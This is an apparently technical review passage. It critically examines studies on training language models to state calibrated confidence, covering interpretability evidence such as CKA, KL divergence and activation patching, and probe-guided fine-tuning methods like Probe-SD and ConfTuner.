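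The logit lens converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer directly into token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. Guo and colleagues used it to track how the confidence digit formed across layers, grouping the digits into low, middle and high. Before confidence training, most of the probability ended up on high digits after right answers and after many wrong ones. After training, it ended up on low digits for wrong answers with low confidence, and confidence in right answers became more moderate.

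They take this as a sign that training refined the late mapping from hidden states to words. However, low-confidence errors are by definition those to which the trained model gave low numbers, so probability on low digits is expected. The final digit also has to emerge in the late layers of any model, so a new number would appear there even if training had mainly changed an evaluation in much earlier layers.

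Guo and colleagues then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the final-layer hidden states at the confidence number. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so a two-dimensional plot can show much of the set's structure. The states formed a blurred gradient from low to high confidence before confidence training and a much cleaner one afterward.

The colours in that plot represent stated confidence, not correctness. The model turns its hidden state into a number at the final layer, so a model that uses more of the scale tends to show a clearer gradient there, even if its numbers are no more accurate. A second plot, which groups answers by outcome, shows wrong answers with low confidence at one end and right answers towards the other, but the group of wrong answers again depends on the number the model wrote.

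### Changes in the reasoning text

Guo and colleagues compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every position to find where the output had changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each token. It is zero if the models agree completely. The divergence per token was highest at the confidence digit and close to zero at the label "Confidence:". It was much lower at individual reasoning tokens than at the digit, but there are so many reasoning tokens that they account for most of the total divergence.

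Guo and colleagues conclude from the per-token figures that training left the reasoning mostly unchanged. The total also matters, because the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses from one of the models. If 200 reasoning tokens contribute 0.01 each and the digit contributes 1, the reasoning accounts for two thirds of the change.

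The model generates its stated confidence after its reasoning and conditions on that text, so small changes in wording can affect the number. In one example from the trained model, the reasoning expresses uncertainty about whether Spanish Town was ever Jamaica's capital, and the stated confidence is 0.05. Training could improve confidence partly by making the model write out doubts in its reasoning, which comparing hidden states only at the confidence digit would miss. The measured totals are approximate because the analysis cut responses off at 512 tokens.

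Features based on these divergences predicted how much the stated confidence on each answer had changed, with an R² of 0.51. This result is partly circular because the features and the outcome both measure how far the two models differ. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome is the size of the change in stated confidence, not the chance that the answer is right.

### Centred kernel alignment

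The strongest claim in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* is that confidence training left the internal representations unchanged. The evidence is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way. Put one model's hidden states for n inputs in the rows of a matrix X, put the other model's in Y, and subtract the average from each column. In its common linear form,

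CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of states are the same apart from a shift, a rotation and a change of overall scale. It is 0 if no activation in one model correlates with any activation in the other. At the confidence position, Guo and colleagues found a flat line at 1.0 from the first layer to the last.

CKA can be almost exactly 1 even if training has replaced all the information about correctness. Suppose the hidden states vary along two independent directions. One represents the content of the text and has a variance of 100, and the other represents an estimate of correctness and has a variance of 1. Training leaves the content direction unchanged but replaces every correctness value with an unrelated one. The content direction then contributes 100² = 10,000 to the numerator, and the correctness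 direction contributes nothing. The denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001, so CKA is 0.9999. A correctness probe fitted before training would now be useless, but the difference from 1.0 would be too small to see on a plot. Even if the correctness direction had a variance of 10, CKA would only fall to 0.99.

Subtracting the averages also hides any change that affects every answer equally, such as a general push towards lower numbers.

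The flat line is hard to reconcile with the PCA plots, which show a clear change in the final layer at the same position. If the two models read identical text for the CKA comparison but wrote their own responses for the plots, the plots may differ only because the models wrote different numbers. But a model computes the probabilities of its confidence digits from the final hidden state just before the number, and training changed those probabilities a great deal. Unless that change came entirely from the output weights, the hidden state must have changed too. A CKA of 1.0 there would then mean that CKA did not detect the change that produced the better numbers.

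### A marker for uncertainty during reasoning

Guo and colleagues also trained Llama to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is a, using the marker loses 1.5a on average and gains 2(1 − a), so it raises the expected reward when a is below 4/7, or about 57%.

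After marker training, unlike after confidence training, CKA fell steadily through the late layers. The KL divergence was also higher at the tokens around the marker, whereas confidence training had mainly changed the digit itself. Both kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places, mainly where the attention and MLP blocks write to the hidden state. Guo and colleagues conclude that the marker required a new internal state, while the confidence number needed only a better readout. The marker model also had supervised training on example responses before its reinforcement learning, which may have contributed to the difference.

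Changing the late layers did not make the marker much better at identifying errors. The last three rows below follow from the averages that Guo and colleagues report over six question sets:

| Uncertainty marker | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18% | 29% |
| Wrong answers with the marker | 46% | 82% |
| Right answers with the marker | 3% | 36% |
| AUROC of the marker | 0.71 | 0.73 |

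The trained model caught many more of its errors, but it also flagged more than a third of its right answers. Most of this change seems to come from a lower threshold for writing the marker. The comparison is rough because the answers changed too. Only 59% of responses contained a final answer line before training, and nearly all did afterwards. Still, hidden states can change a lot while the report's ability to rank answers changes little, so CKA is a poor guide to the quality of the internal estimate, whether it shows a large change or a small one.

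### Patching the confidence digit

Guo and colleagues used patching to test whether the model computes its confidence in the hidden state at the confidence digits. Replacing that state caused almost no disruption, while replacing the state at random positions in the reasoning had much larger effects. They suggest that the model forms its confidence over the course of the reasoning and only reveals it at the digits. They call this evidence suggestive because each patch changes the state at a single token.

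The result at the digit may reflect the position of the patch. The model chooses each digit from the hidden state at the previous token, so replacing the state at the digit's own position cannot change that digit. It can only affect later tokens, and very little text follows the confidence number. With a decimal such as 0.9, a patch at the leading zero could influence the 9, but nearly every report begins with the same zero.

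*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that restoring Gemma's late-layer state just before the rating recovered almost all of the lost confidence. The near-zero effect in Llama therefore suggests that the patch came one position too late. The larger effect of patching the reasoning doesn't show that uncertainty is stored there, because a patch early in a response can disturb everything after it, including the answer. A more informative test would copy the state at the position before the digit from one question to another on the same topic.

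### Training the decision to delegate

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a workshop study of Llama-3.1-8B, looks for a specific internal signal at the point where the model reports its confidence. The researchers first have the model answer a question directly and measure its uncertainty over the answer options. They then compare that uncertainty with the confidence the model states in a separate run. They also use a Delegate Game, in which the model either answers a question or delegates it.

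Even the pretrained model's stated confidence agreed with its direct-answer uncertainty better than chance, and the agreement improved after instruction tuning and fine-tuning. The hidden states where the model reports its confidence also gained information about that uncertainty, and the direction for stated confidence aligned with the direction for answer certainty. Intervening on these directions changed the reports but left accuracy mostly unchanged.

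A stronger readout of the original uncertainty signal would produce this pattern, but so could reliance on a different signal that correlates with it. The hidden state from which a model writes a number must contain whatever determines that number. If training made the reports follow question difficulty, and difficulty correlates with direct-answer uncertainty, a probe would decode uncertainty better at the report position even though the model wasn't using the original signal. The measure also reflects how settled the answer is rather than whether it is correct.

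The transfer between tasks is harder to explain as a change in wording. Fine-tuning on the Delegate Game improved stated confidence, although the training labels only distinguished answering from delegating. The model didn't practice writing numbers, so it can't have learned a new scale for them directly. Training probably changed something that both the decision and the report use. This could still be a substitute for internal uncertainty, since a model that learned which questions tend to be answered wrong would delegate them and also report lower confidence in them.

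Other kinds of confidence training transfer less well. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compares stating a confidence number with choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to get right. Training on the numbers didn't improve the choices, as it should have if both tasks drew on the same internal confidence values. The shared signal in the delegation study may therefore depend on the tasks or the training method.

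*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a method called ESMA to improve models' judgements about what they know. It attributes the gains to a small subset of weights, using a parameter-patching analysis that works on a model's weights instead of its hidden states. Changing those weights could link an existing internal estimate to the report, but it could also alter the estimate itself if the weights are in an early layer, so what the weights do matters more than how many there are. In one control, the models learned fictional facts before ESMA training on real trivia. Their judgements about the fictional facts also improved, so ESMA had not just taught them which trivia questions they could answer.

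### Making confidence depend on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found that without this training, models hardly use the answer when they rate their confidence in it, so they trained models to do so. To test this in the untrained models, they gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same question with different answers. They compared the models' probabilities for each confidence rating using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. Most divergences were near 0, although some were much larger. Models that rate almost everything near the top will rate different answers alike, so the low divergences don't show that the models lack an internal evaluation of the answer.

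The training used about 1,000 to 2,000 trivia questions that each model answered correctly by default. Each question came with a right answer and a wrong one sampled from the same model. The loss pushed the confidence distributions for the two answers apart, gave the right answer the higher average confidence, and pulled the sum of the two averages towards 1. Another term preserved the model's ability to answer questions.

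The training pairs every question with one right and one wrong answer. This removes the most obvious shortcut, because recognising the question gives no clue to the correct rating and the model has to use the answer. For Gemma on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.06. On logic questions from LogiQA, which the training didn't include, AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58, although ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.12.

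Seo, Lim and Kim then replaced the answer with padding tokens. The untrained models remained confident, while the trained models' confidence dropped sharply. They also used attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers to estimate how strongly one part of a text draws on another. After training, the confidence rating drew more on the answer.

A third analysis followed one example through Gemma's training using integrated gradients. This method estimates how much each input token contributes to the output by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The answer token "Exile" was not among the ten most influential tokens before training. It ranked eighth after 200 steps, first after 400 and third after 500.

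These results support the claim that the confidence rating came to depend more on the answer. They are weaker evidence about what the model reads from the answer, and the training loss directly required the dependence. Some of the drop in confidence could also be a reaction to the padding, which is unusual input. Attention rollout describes where attention goes but doesn't test whether that attention causes the rating.

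The model may have learned to use the probability of the answer. In every training pair, the right answer is to a question the model gets right by default, and the wrong answer comes from random sampling, so the right answer will usually be the more probable of the two. A model could fit many of these pairs by checking how probable the answer is. Training would then have taught it to report information that Gemma 3 largely doesn't use when it rates itself without training. The model could also have learned a general ability to judge whether any answer looks plausible, as Kapoor and colleagues' results with Mistral suggest. A correctness probe from before the training would help show whether the model's internal evaluation already existed, but the analysis in *ADVICE* doesn't include one.

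### Probes after training

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, fitted correctness probes to Eternis-Forecaster 8B (EF-8B), a version of Qwen3-8B trained further to forecast news events. It is unclear whether this further training counts as confidence training. Sarfati and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning based on verifiable rewards, which usually rewards only right answers, but they don't specify the reward. The prompts in the forecasting data, however, list a reward of −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one, which are the RLCR rewards minus 1. If the actual rewards matched the prompts, EF-8B had the same kind of training as Guo and colleagues' model.

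On 3,020 forecasts, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence (ECE 0.044 versus 0.093) but no better at distinguishing right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758). EF-8B was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. Relabelling those stated values as 70% and 44% could correct them without access to the hidden states.

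Sarfati and colleagues conclude more broadly that the activations contain more information than the model can put into words. The nearly equal AUROCs don't support that conclusion for EF-8B on this test set. The evidence is better for two GLM models that they tested without any forecasting training:

| AUROC | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.756–0.758 | 0.756–0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 |
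| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 |

After cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer or the confidence number were removed, the probe's advantage remained clear only in GLM-4.5-Air. The contrast with EF-8B would be expected if training had brought EF-8B's stated confidence up to the level of its internal signal. But the GLM models come from a different family, and only the same measurements on Qwen3-8B could show whether EF-8B had such a gap before training.

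The prompt alone also explains much of what the EF-8B probe detects. Probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model started reasoning. The prompts include news articles, and EF-8B was right 86 to 94% of the time when these mentioned the correct answer but only 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe or a confidence report could do well mainly by reflecting how useful the articles were. The articles' usefulness is reasonable evidence for a forecast, but judging it doesn't require the model to evaluate its own answer. The larger EF-32B stated almost the same confidence whether or not it reasoned first, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions.

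In a separate experiment on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues come closest to comparing the correctness information in hidden states before and after training. They trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, a form of reinforcement learning that optimises the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately. They then fitted new probes to the hidden state just before the final answer, both for the model before DCPO and for the model after it. The test used 145 competition problems with four attempts at each.

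| AUROC on competition mathematics | Untrained Qwen3-8B | After DCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh correctness probe | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Token probability over the whole response | 0.752 | 0.865 |

The probe's AUROC rose by 0.035, which could mean that training gave the model a better estimate of its own correctness. But the AUROC for token probability rose by 0.113, so the trained model's errors may just have been easier to detect. The probes read each model's own solutions, which came from different prompts, and the training rewarded correct solutions as well as good confidence reports. Any of these differences could have raised the probe's AUROC.

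The math problems used to train the probes also overlapped with the DCPO training data, so Sarfati and colleagues caution against treating similar probe performance as evidence that training leaves correctness representations unchanged. The comparison's results are also mixed, because the probe's calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.083 to 0.143.

### Reusing a probe from before training

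None of these studies fits a correctness probe before confidence training and then applies it unchanged to the trained model's hidden states at the answer. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether confidence training sharpens or degrades the signal their probes detect.

The experiment would be fairly simple to run on Guo and colleagues' two versions of Llama. The untrained model would answer several thousand questions, and the researchers would fit a probe to its hidden states at the last token of each answer. They would then give the trained model the same questions and answers and apply the same probe to its hidden states. Both models would read identical text, so errors that were easier to detect couldn't explain an improvement. Neither model would have written a confidence number yet. If the probe failed on the trained model, new probes at every layer would show whether the information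 was still there.

Detecting small differences would require a large test set. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.80 is about 0.014, so a difference of 0.02 between two separate samples could easily be due to chance. Scoring both models on the same answers would cancel part of that noise.

Using identical text also has a drawback. Reinforcement learning may improve confidence by changing how the model reasons, and a trained model that reads the untrained model's reasoning can't benefit from that change. A second run on the trained model's own responses would capture it, but the two models' errors would again differ. Guo and colleagues' model would be a good place to start because its accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

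## Training a model to say what a probe reads

A researcher can choose which signal a model learns to report as its confidence, instead of finding out after training. A probe estimates from the model's hidden states how likely each answer is to be right, and fine-tuning teaches the model to state that estimate as its confidence. If the model's reports are poor only because they don't reflect its internal estimate, this training should work well and need little data.

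### Probe scores as training labels

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. Asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, Qwen3-14B answered York instead of Glasgow and stated 85% confidence. A probe reading the model's hidden state just before the answer estimated a 66% chance that the answer would be right. The researchers changed 85 to 66 in the text, left the wrong answer in place and trained the model on the result. After training on thousands of such examples, the model can state its confidence without the probe. Miao and Ungar also aligned stated confidence with a probe's estimates, but they did so by steering the model, which requires running the probe on every question.

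Accuracy labels can depend on facts the model doesn't represent. A probe score is a fixed function of one hidden state, so the information needed to compute it was in the model when it answered. The trained model could still learn to predict the score without using that hidden state. If the probe gives low scores to questions about obscure people, for example, the model can fit the labels by reporting low confidence on those questions. Quick learning wouldn't rule this out, because such patterns may also be easy to learn. ConfTuner needed only 2,000 examples, and it didn't use a probe.

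The probe may also measure something other than correctness. *Not One Belief* fitted a correctness probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers in a conversation and froze it. After the user spoke again, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. A model trained to repeat such a score might partly be reporting which answer it is keeping.

Labels can also come from a model's own sampled answers instead of its hidden states. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models to add hedges that reflect how much their sampled answers vary, while keeping the distribution of answers the same. This trains the models to report how consistent their answers are, whether or not those answers are right.

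### Probe-targeted fine-tuning in eight models

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) tested probe labels on eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models' stated confidence averaged about 95 to 99%, while probes ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the eight. Training added low-rank adapters to parts of the attention and MLP blocks but did not change the final step, which converts hidden states into token probabilities.

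In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap and reached an AUROC of 0.797. That AUROC comes from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, not from the number the model writes, so a user who sees only the text wouldn't get the full benefit.

A recovery of 115% means that stated confidence ranked answers better than the probe that supplied its labels. How far recovery exceeds 100% depends on how it is defined. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and training raises that of stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.83, recovery is 104% as a ratio of the two final AUROCs, 110% if both are measured from the chance level of 0.50, and 112% as a share of the original gap. Scores varied by about 0.01 to 0.02 between training runs, so a small excess could be random variation.

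If the trained model's stated confidence is really more accurate than the probe, the probe's accuracy isn't an upper limit on what the model can report. One explanation is that the probe's scores, used as training labels, contain errors peculiar to individual questions, and a model trained on thousands of them may learn the general pattern without those errors. The model can also use other layers and positions, or combine features in ways that a linear probe can't. In both cases, training could have improved only how well the model reports information it already had. But stated confidence could also become more accurate than the probe if training had improved the internal estimate, or had taught the model which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

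Cacioli used activation patching to look for the change. Patching hidden states at the confidence token transferred 91% of the effect in the forward direction and 89% in reverse. Patching in the middle of the question left the reports at chance. The effect grew almost steadily with layer depth (rank correlation 0.976). Cacioli takes these results as support for the view that stated confidence fails because of routing, meaning the readout doesn't carry the available information to the report. The experiments don't trace the effect to specific components.

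These results show where the improved report is present, but not where it originates. Patching the last layers at the confidence position should transfer the number regardless of what produced it, and the effect should grow with depth because later layers have computed more of the number. The middle of the question is a weak control, since the model hasn't answered yet and can't have evaluated its answer. Patching the end of the answer would be more informative, because Gemma 3 27B stores its evaluation there. If training had improved only the readout, hidden states from that position should work equally well whether they came from the trained or the untrained model.

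In the patching experiments, 83% of the answers stayed the same. Cacioli counts this as evidence that the intervention is selective, but a patch that affected only the confidence report would have changed none of them. Fine-tuning could change answers too, because the adapters are active both when the model writes its answer and when it rates that answer. If fine-tuning did change answers, the AUROC could rise partly because the new errors were easier to recognise than the old ones.

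### A failed attempt with Gemma 3 4B

An earlier experiment by Cacioli shows that badly chosen labels can make this kind of training fail even when the hidden states contain useful information. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554 on trivia questions, while a probe on a middle layer reached 0.837. The labels came from ten sampled answers per question instead of a probe, and ranged from 5% to 95%. Cacioli preregistered the plan, including the conditions for stopping.

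To avoid training the model on false answers, the plan kept only questions where its most common answer was right. This left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, most of them with a label of 95%. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the condition for stopping. According to Cacioli, the filter had removed almost every example of low confidence, so the model could fit the labels well by always writing 95%.

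Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled labels scored 0.501, although it fitted its training labels about as closely. Learning the format therefore wasn't enough, and the model needed labels it could predict on new questions.

The rescued model wrote 5% for 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77% were right. Both numbers were too extreme by 17 to 18 percentage points. The training labels help explain this, since Gemma had got 85% of the training questions either right every time or wrong every time. Under a screen that Cacioli adapted from validity checks in clinical questionnaires, the confidence signal improved only from "invalid" to "indeterminate".

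The rescue is weak evidence that training repaired the readout. Cacioli found no reliable improvement in ranking among questions of similar difficulty, so the model may have learned to recognise hard questions. Accuracy also fell again, to 49.7%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* compares the trained model's 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten samples, and attributes the difference to compressing ten samples into one report. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten answers were right, so a user without the answer key couldn't get that score by sampling.

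### Self-distillation in reasoning models

Xi and colleagues call their method probe-guided self-distillation, or Probe-SD. They used Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two models that reason in writing before they answer. For each of 15,000 trivia questions, they sampled 20 responses, scored them with the probe and kept at most one. They replaced the confidence number at the end and any others in the reasoning. Another language model then rejected responses whose wording clashed with the new number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35%. The final training set had 10,000 responses.

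The training questions came from TriviaQA. The out-of-domain figures below average three other sets of factual questions, with results for Qwen3-14B:

| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
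| Trained with the original numbers | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Trained with empirical accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| The probe, on the original model | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

Rescaling the original numbers gave an even lower ECE on TriviaQA than training did, so the low ECE there isn't remarkable. The gains in AUROC and on the other question sets are more important, since rescaling can't explain them. These gains came from the new labels, since training on responses that kept their original numbers hardly improved the model's confidence. Ministral's ECE on the other sets also fell, from 0.634 to 0.140.

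The check on wording does not show how the model computes its confidence number. The check selected examples in which doubtful reasoning came with a low number and assured reasoning with a high one. A model trained on these examples could partly learn to choose a number that matches the tone of its own reasoning. The information might still come from the hidden states, but it would reach the report through that tone instead of directly from the state the probe reads.

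Before settling on supervised training, Xi and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B with a reward like RLCR's. None of their runs moved the stated confidence. In the longest, of 437 steps, the average stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Supervised training with probe labels, starting from the same model, brought its ECE on TriviaQA down to 0.031, so the model could learn to give much better calibrated reports than reinforcement learning produced.

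Wang and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that reinforcement learning can rarely reward low numbers if the model almost never writes them. Similarly, the filtered Gemma experiment failed because its training examples contained almost no low numbers. However, Xi and colleagues had tuned their runs only lightly, and RLCR has worked on other models.

### A less accurate label that trained a better model

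Empirical accuracy is the share of a question's sampled answers that are right. Lin and colleagues used a version of it as a label. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports that simple fine-tuning on stated confidence can produce good calibration under suitable conditions. Xi and colleagues found that, with ten samples per question, empirical accuracy estimated a question's true accuracy with a root mean square error of 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score. Even so, the model trained on probe scores was better calibrated than the one trained on empirical accuracy.

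To find out why, they built two sets of hybrid labels for Qwen. The first ranked the examples by empirical accuracy but used the probe's scores as values, so the example with the highest accuracy got the highest probe score, and so on. The second ranked the examples by probe score and used the empirical accuracies as values. The last column below is the correlation between the trained model's stated confidence and the labels it was trained on, measured on 1,000 training questions.

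| Ranking from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | Fit to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical accuracy | Empirical accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.858 |
| Empirical accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.872 |
| Probe | Empirical accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.903 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.920 |

The probe's values are less extreme, which helped on TriviaQA but not elsewhere. On the other sets, most of the improvement came from the probe's ranking of the questions. There, 92% of the ranking's advantage in Brier score came from questions that the trained models almost never answered correctly. On these questions, the model trained on empirical accuracy stated an average confidence of 29%, while the model trained on the same set of values, reassigned to follow the probe's ranking, stated 18%.

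Xi and colleagues suggest that probe labels are easier to learn than labels based on empirical accuracy. The probe's ranking depends on information in the hidden states, so a model can learn to predict it from the question and its own reasoning. Empirical accuracy also reflects differences that the hidden states don't encode, which the model can only memorise for each training question. The better fit to probe-ranked labels supports this explanation, although Xi and colleagues say it doesn't prove it.

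Labels that reflected only a question's topic or obscurity would be easy for almost any language model to learn, so easy learning doesn't show that the labels carry information about the model's own knowledge. Training Ministral on Qwen's probe scores would test this. If Ministral predicted Qwen's errors as well as Qwen did, the labels would contain little that depends on access to Qwen's internal state. Kapoor and colleagues' result with Mistral and LLaMA-2 makes that outcome a serious possibility.

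Kale also found that probe scores make good labels, in a method called future confidence distillation. It doesn't train the language model at all. Kale first fits a correctness probe to hidden states from after the model's answer. A second predictor then learns to estimate that probe's scores from hidden states before the answer. It does better than a probe trained on the same early states with ordinary right-or-wrong labels:

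| AUROC, average of five open models | Early states, right-or-wrong labels | Early states, later probe's scores | Later states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

A graded score may be a less noisy label than a single right or wrong outcome, which can be a matter of luck. The distilled predictor was already better calibrated than the ordinary probe when each had 25 training examples, and it improved little after 300 to 400. But the comparison isn't equal, because the later probe had learned from the full training set of about a thousand graded answers, so the result doesn't mean that good confidence estimates need only 25. The experiment shows what the early hidden states can predict, but Kale never trains the model's words, so it doesn't show how easily the model can learn to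 report that prediction.

### Knowing the question and judging the answer

The probe that supplies the labels for Probe-SD is much better at identifying questions the model can answer than at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For Qwen, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.948 over all answers. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, using all four question sets, the AUROC was 0.650. Counting how often each answer appeared among the samples did about as well, at 0.637. When the probe chose the best answer from several samples, it was about as accurate as a majority vote.

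The training data contained even less information about individual answers. For each question, Xi and colleagues considered the sampled responses in order, starting with the one whose probe score was closest to the question's average. The labels on the chosen responses therefore correlated at 0.987 with those averages. In a second version of the method, they used the average itself as the label, which gave no information about the particular answer. This version still produced the full benefit. ECE on the other question sets fell further, from 0.113 to 0.099, and AUROC stayed about the same.

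A report of this kind can still be useful and rest on real information about what the model knows, but it may give similar numbers to incompatible answers. Xi and colleagues found that the trained model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question totaled 138% on average. Consistent probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The original model's total was 229%, so training had reduced the inconsistency without removing it.

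The trained model is also overconfident where the probe is. In a separate run on multiple-choice questions, Xi and colleagues changed the order of the options and examined cases where Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time. The probe's confidence in these answers averaged 67%, and a model trained on its scores stated 69%. This is lower than the original model's 89%, but still far too high for answers that were right about 5% of the time. Fine-tuning on probe scores can't be expected to correct a misconception that the probe doesn't detect.

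### The trained model's own hidden states

Xi and colleagues probed only the original reasoning model and compared the probe's scores with the confidence the trained model writes. On TriviaQA, the trained model's stated confidence correlated at 0.91 with the probe and at 0.77 with the original model's stated confidence. This shows that the trained model learned the labels, but because the study didn't measure that model's hidden states, it can't show which of them produce the number or whether training changed its internal estimate.

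The probe reads the reasoning version of Qwen3-14B, but Probe-SD trains the base version, which has not had the later training that produced the reasoning version. Xi and colleagues say that their explanation depends on the two versions sharing the relevant representation. This is plausible because Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests often carry over between related models, but no one has checked it for this probe.

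Xi and colleagues also trained the reasoning version, which is the model the probe reads, on the same data. If the method worked by connecting the probe's signal to the output, this version might do better than the base version. Its AUROC was almost the same, at 0.926 on TriviaQA and 0.774 on the other sets, compared with 0.928 and 0.783 for the base version. The two versions may share the signal, or both may learn the labels from something simpler, such as the type of question.

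Starting from the base version raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 75%, mostly because the model recalled the correct answer in its reasoning more often. The same improvement appeared when the researchers left the confidence numbers unchanged, so the probe labels didn't cause it.

As with Guo and colleagues' Llama model, reusing a correctness probe fitted before training would test directly whether the internal estimate changed.

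### The route that ordinary confidence training takes

Poor stated confidence is not a fixed limit of these models. Fine-tuning a model on probe labels can teach it to state confidence numbers that rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct about as well as a probe on its hidden states does. This result would be expected if the link between the model's internal uncertainty and its stated confidence had been weak or missing before training. It does not prove that explanation, because a model could also fit the labels using its knowledge of which questions are hard.

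Even if probe-trained models do use the probe's signal, models with ordinary confidence training may not. RLCR and ConfTuner reward confidence numbers that match correctness, whatever information the model uses to produce them. The model could lower its loss by using the probe's signal, the topic of the question, the tone of the reasoning or the probability of the answer. Training will tend to strengthen whichever of these is easiest to use at the start, and the sharper late-layer readout that *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* describes could draw on any of them.

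Xi and colleagues' comparison with ConfTuner gives some reason to think that the routes differ. ConfTuner learned from right-or-wrong verdicts without probe scores, yet it ranked answers slightly better than the probe did on the three other question sets. When ConfTuner and Probe-SD both started from the reasoning version of Qwen, ConfTuner had a higher AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions (0.77 against 0.66), but a slightly lower one on NQ-open (0.78 against 0.80). The ConfTuner figures come from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable.

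The two methods also differ in how closely the final confidence number matches the reasoning. In about a fifth of responses, the model mentions a confidence number while it is still reasoning. The final number differed from this earlier one by more than 20 points in 28% of these cases for ConfTuner and 0.1% for Probe-SD. In a typical ConfTuner response, the reasoning ends with a confidence of about 60%, but the model then states 20%. Some difference between the methods is expected, because ConfTuner trains only the final number while Probe-SD trains both numbers to agree. Still, ConfTuner's final number can't simply be a copy of the one in the reasoning.

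Researchers could test whether the two methods use the same internal signal by erasing, from both trained models' hidden states, the direction that the probe reads just before the answer. They could then measure how well each model's stated confidence still ranks answers to new questions, and erase random directions as a control. If Probe-SD's reports ranked answers no better than chance while ConfTuner's still ranked them well, ordinary training would have taught the model to base its reports on a different internal signal.

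## What trained confidence tracks on new questions and tasks

New kinds of question can be used to test what trained confidence reports depend on without access to the model's weights. Reports that depend on a general internal state, such as how settled the model is on its answer, should carry over to unfamiliar topics, new formats and decisions about whether to answer, while reports that depend on a learned substitute should not. The test has to measure whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, as well as calibration, because, as *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model that always states a number near its base accuracy has an acceptable ECE.

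### Accuracy near the training data, consistency farther away

The most detailed study of transfer is *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, by Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They used five question sets: academic questions from MMLU-Pro in four-option and ten-option versions, medical questions from MedMCQA with four options, and generated arithmetic problems in four-option and ten-option versions. In each set, they held out whole topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, for testing.

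A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its output consistency is

1 − H / log M,

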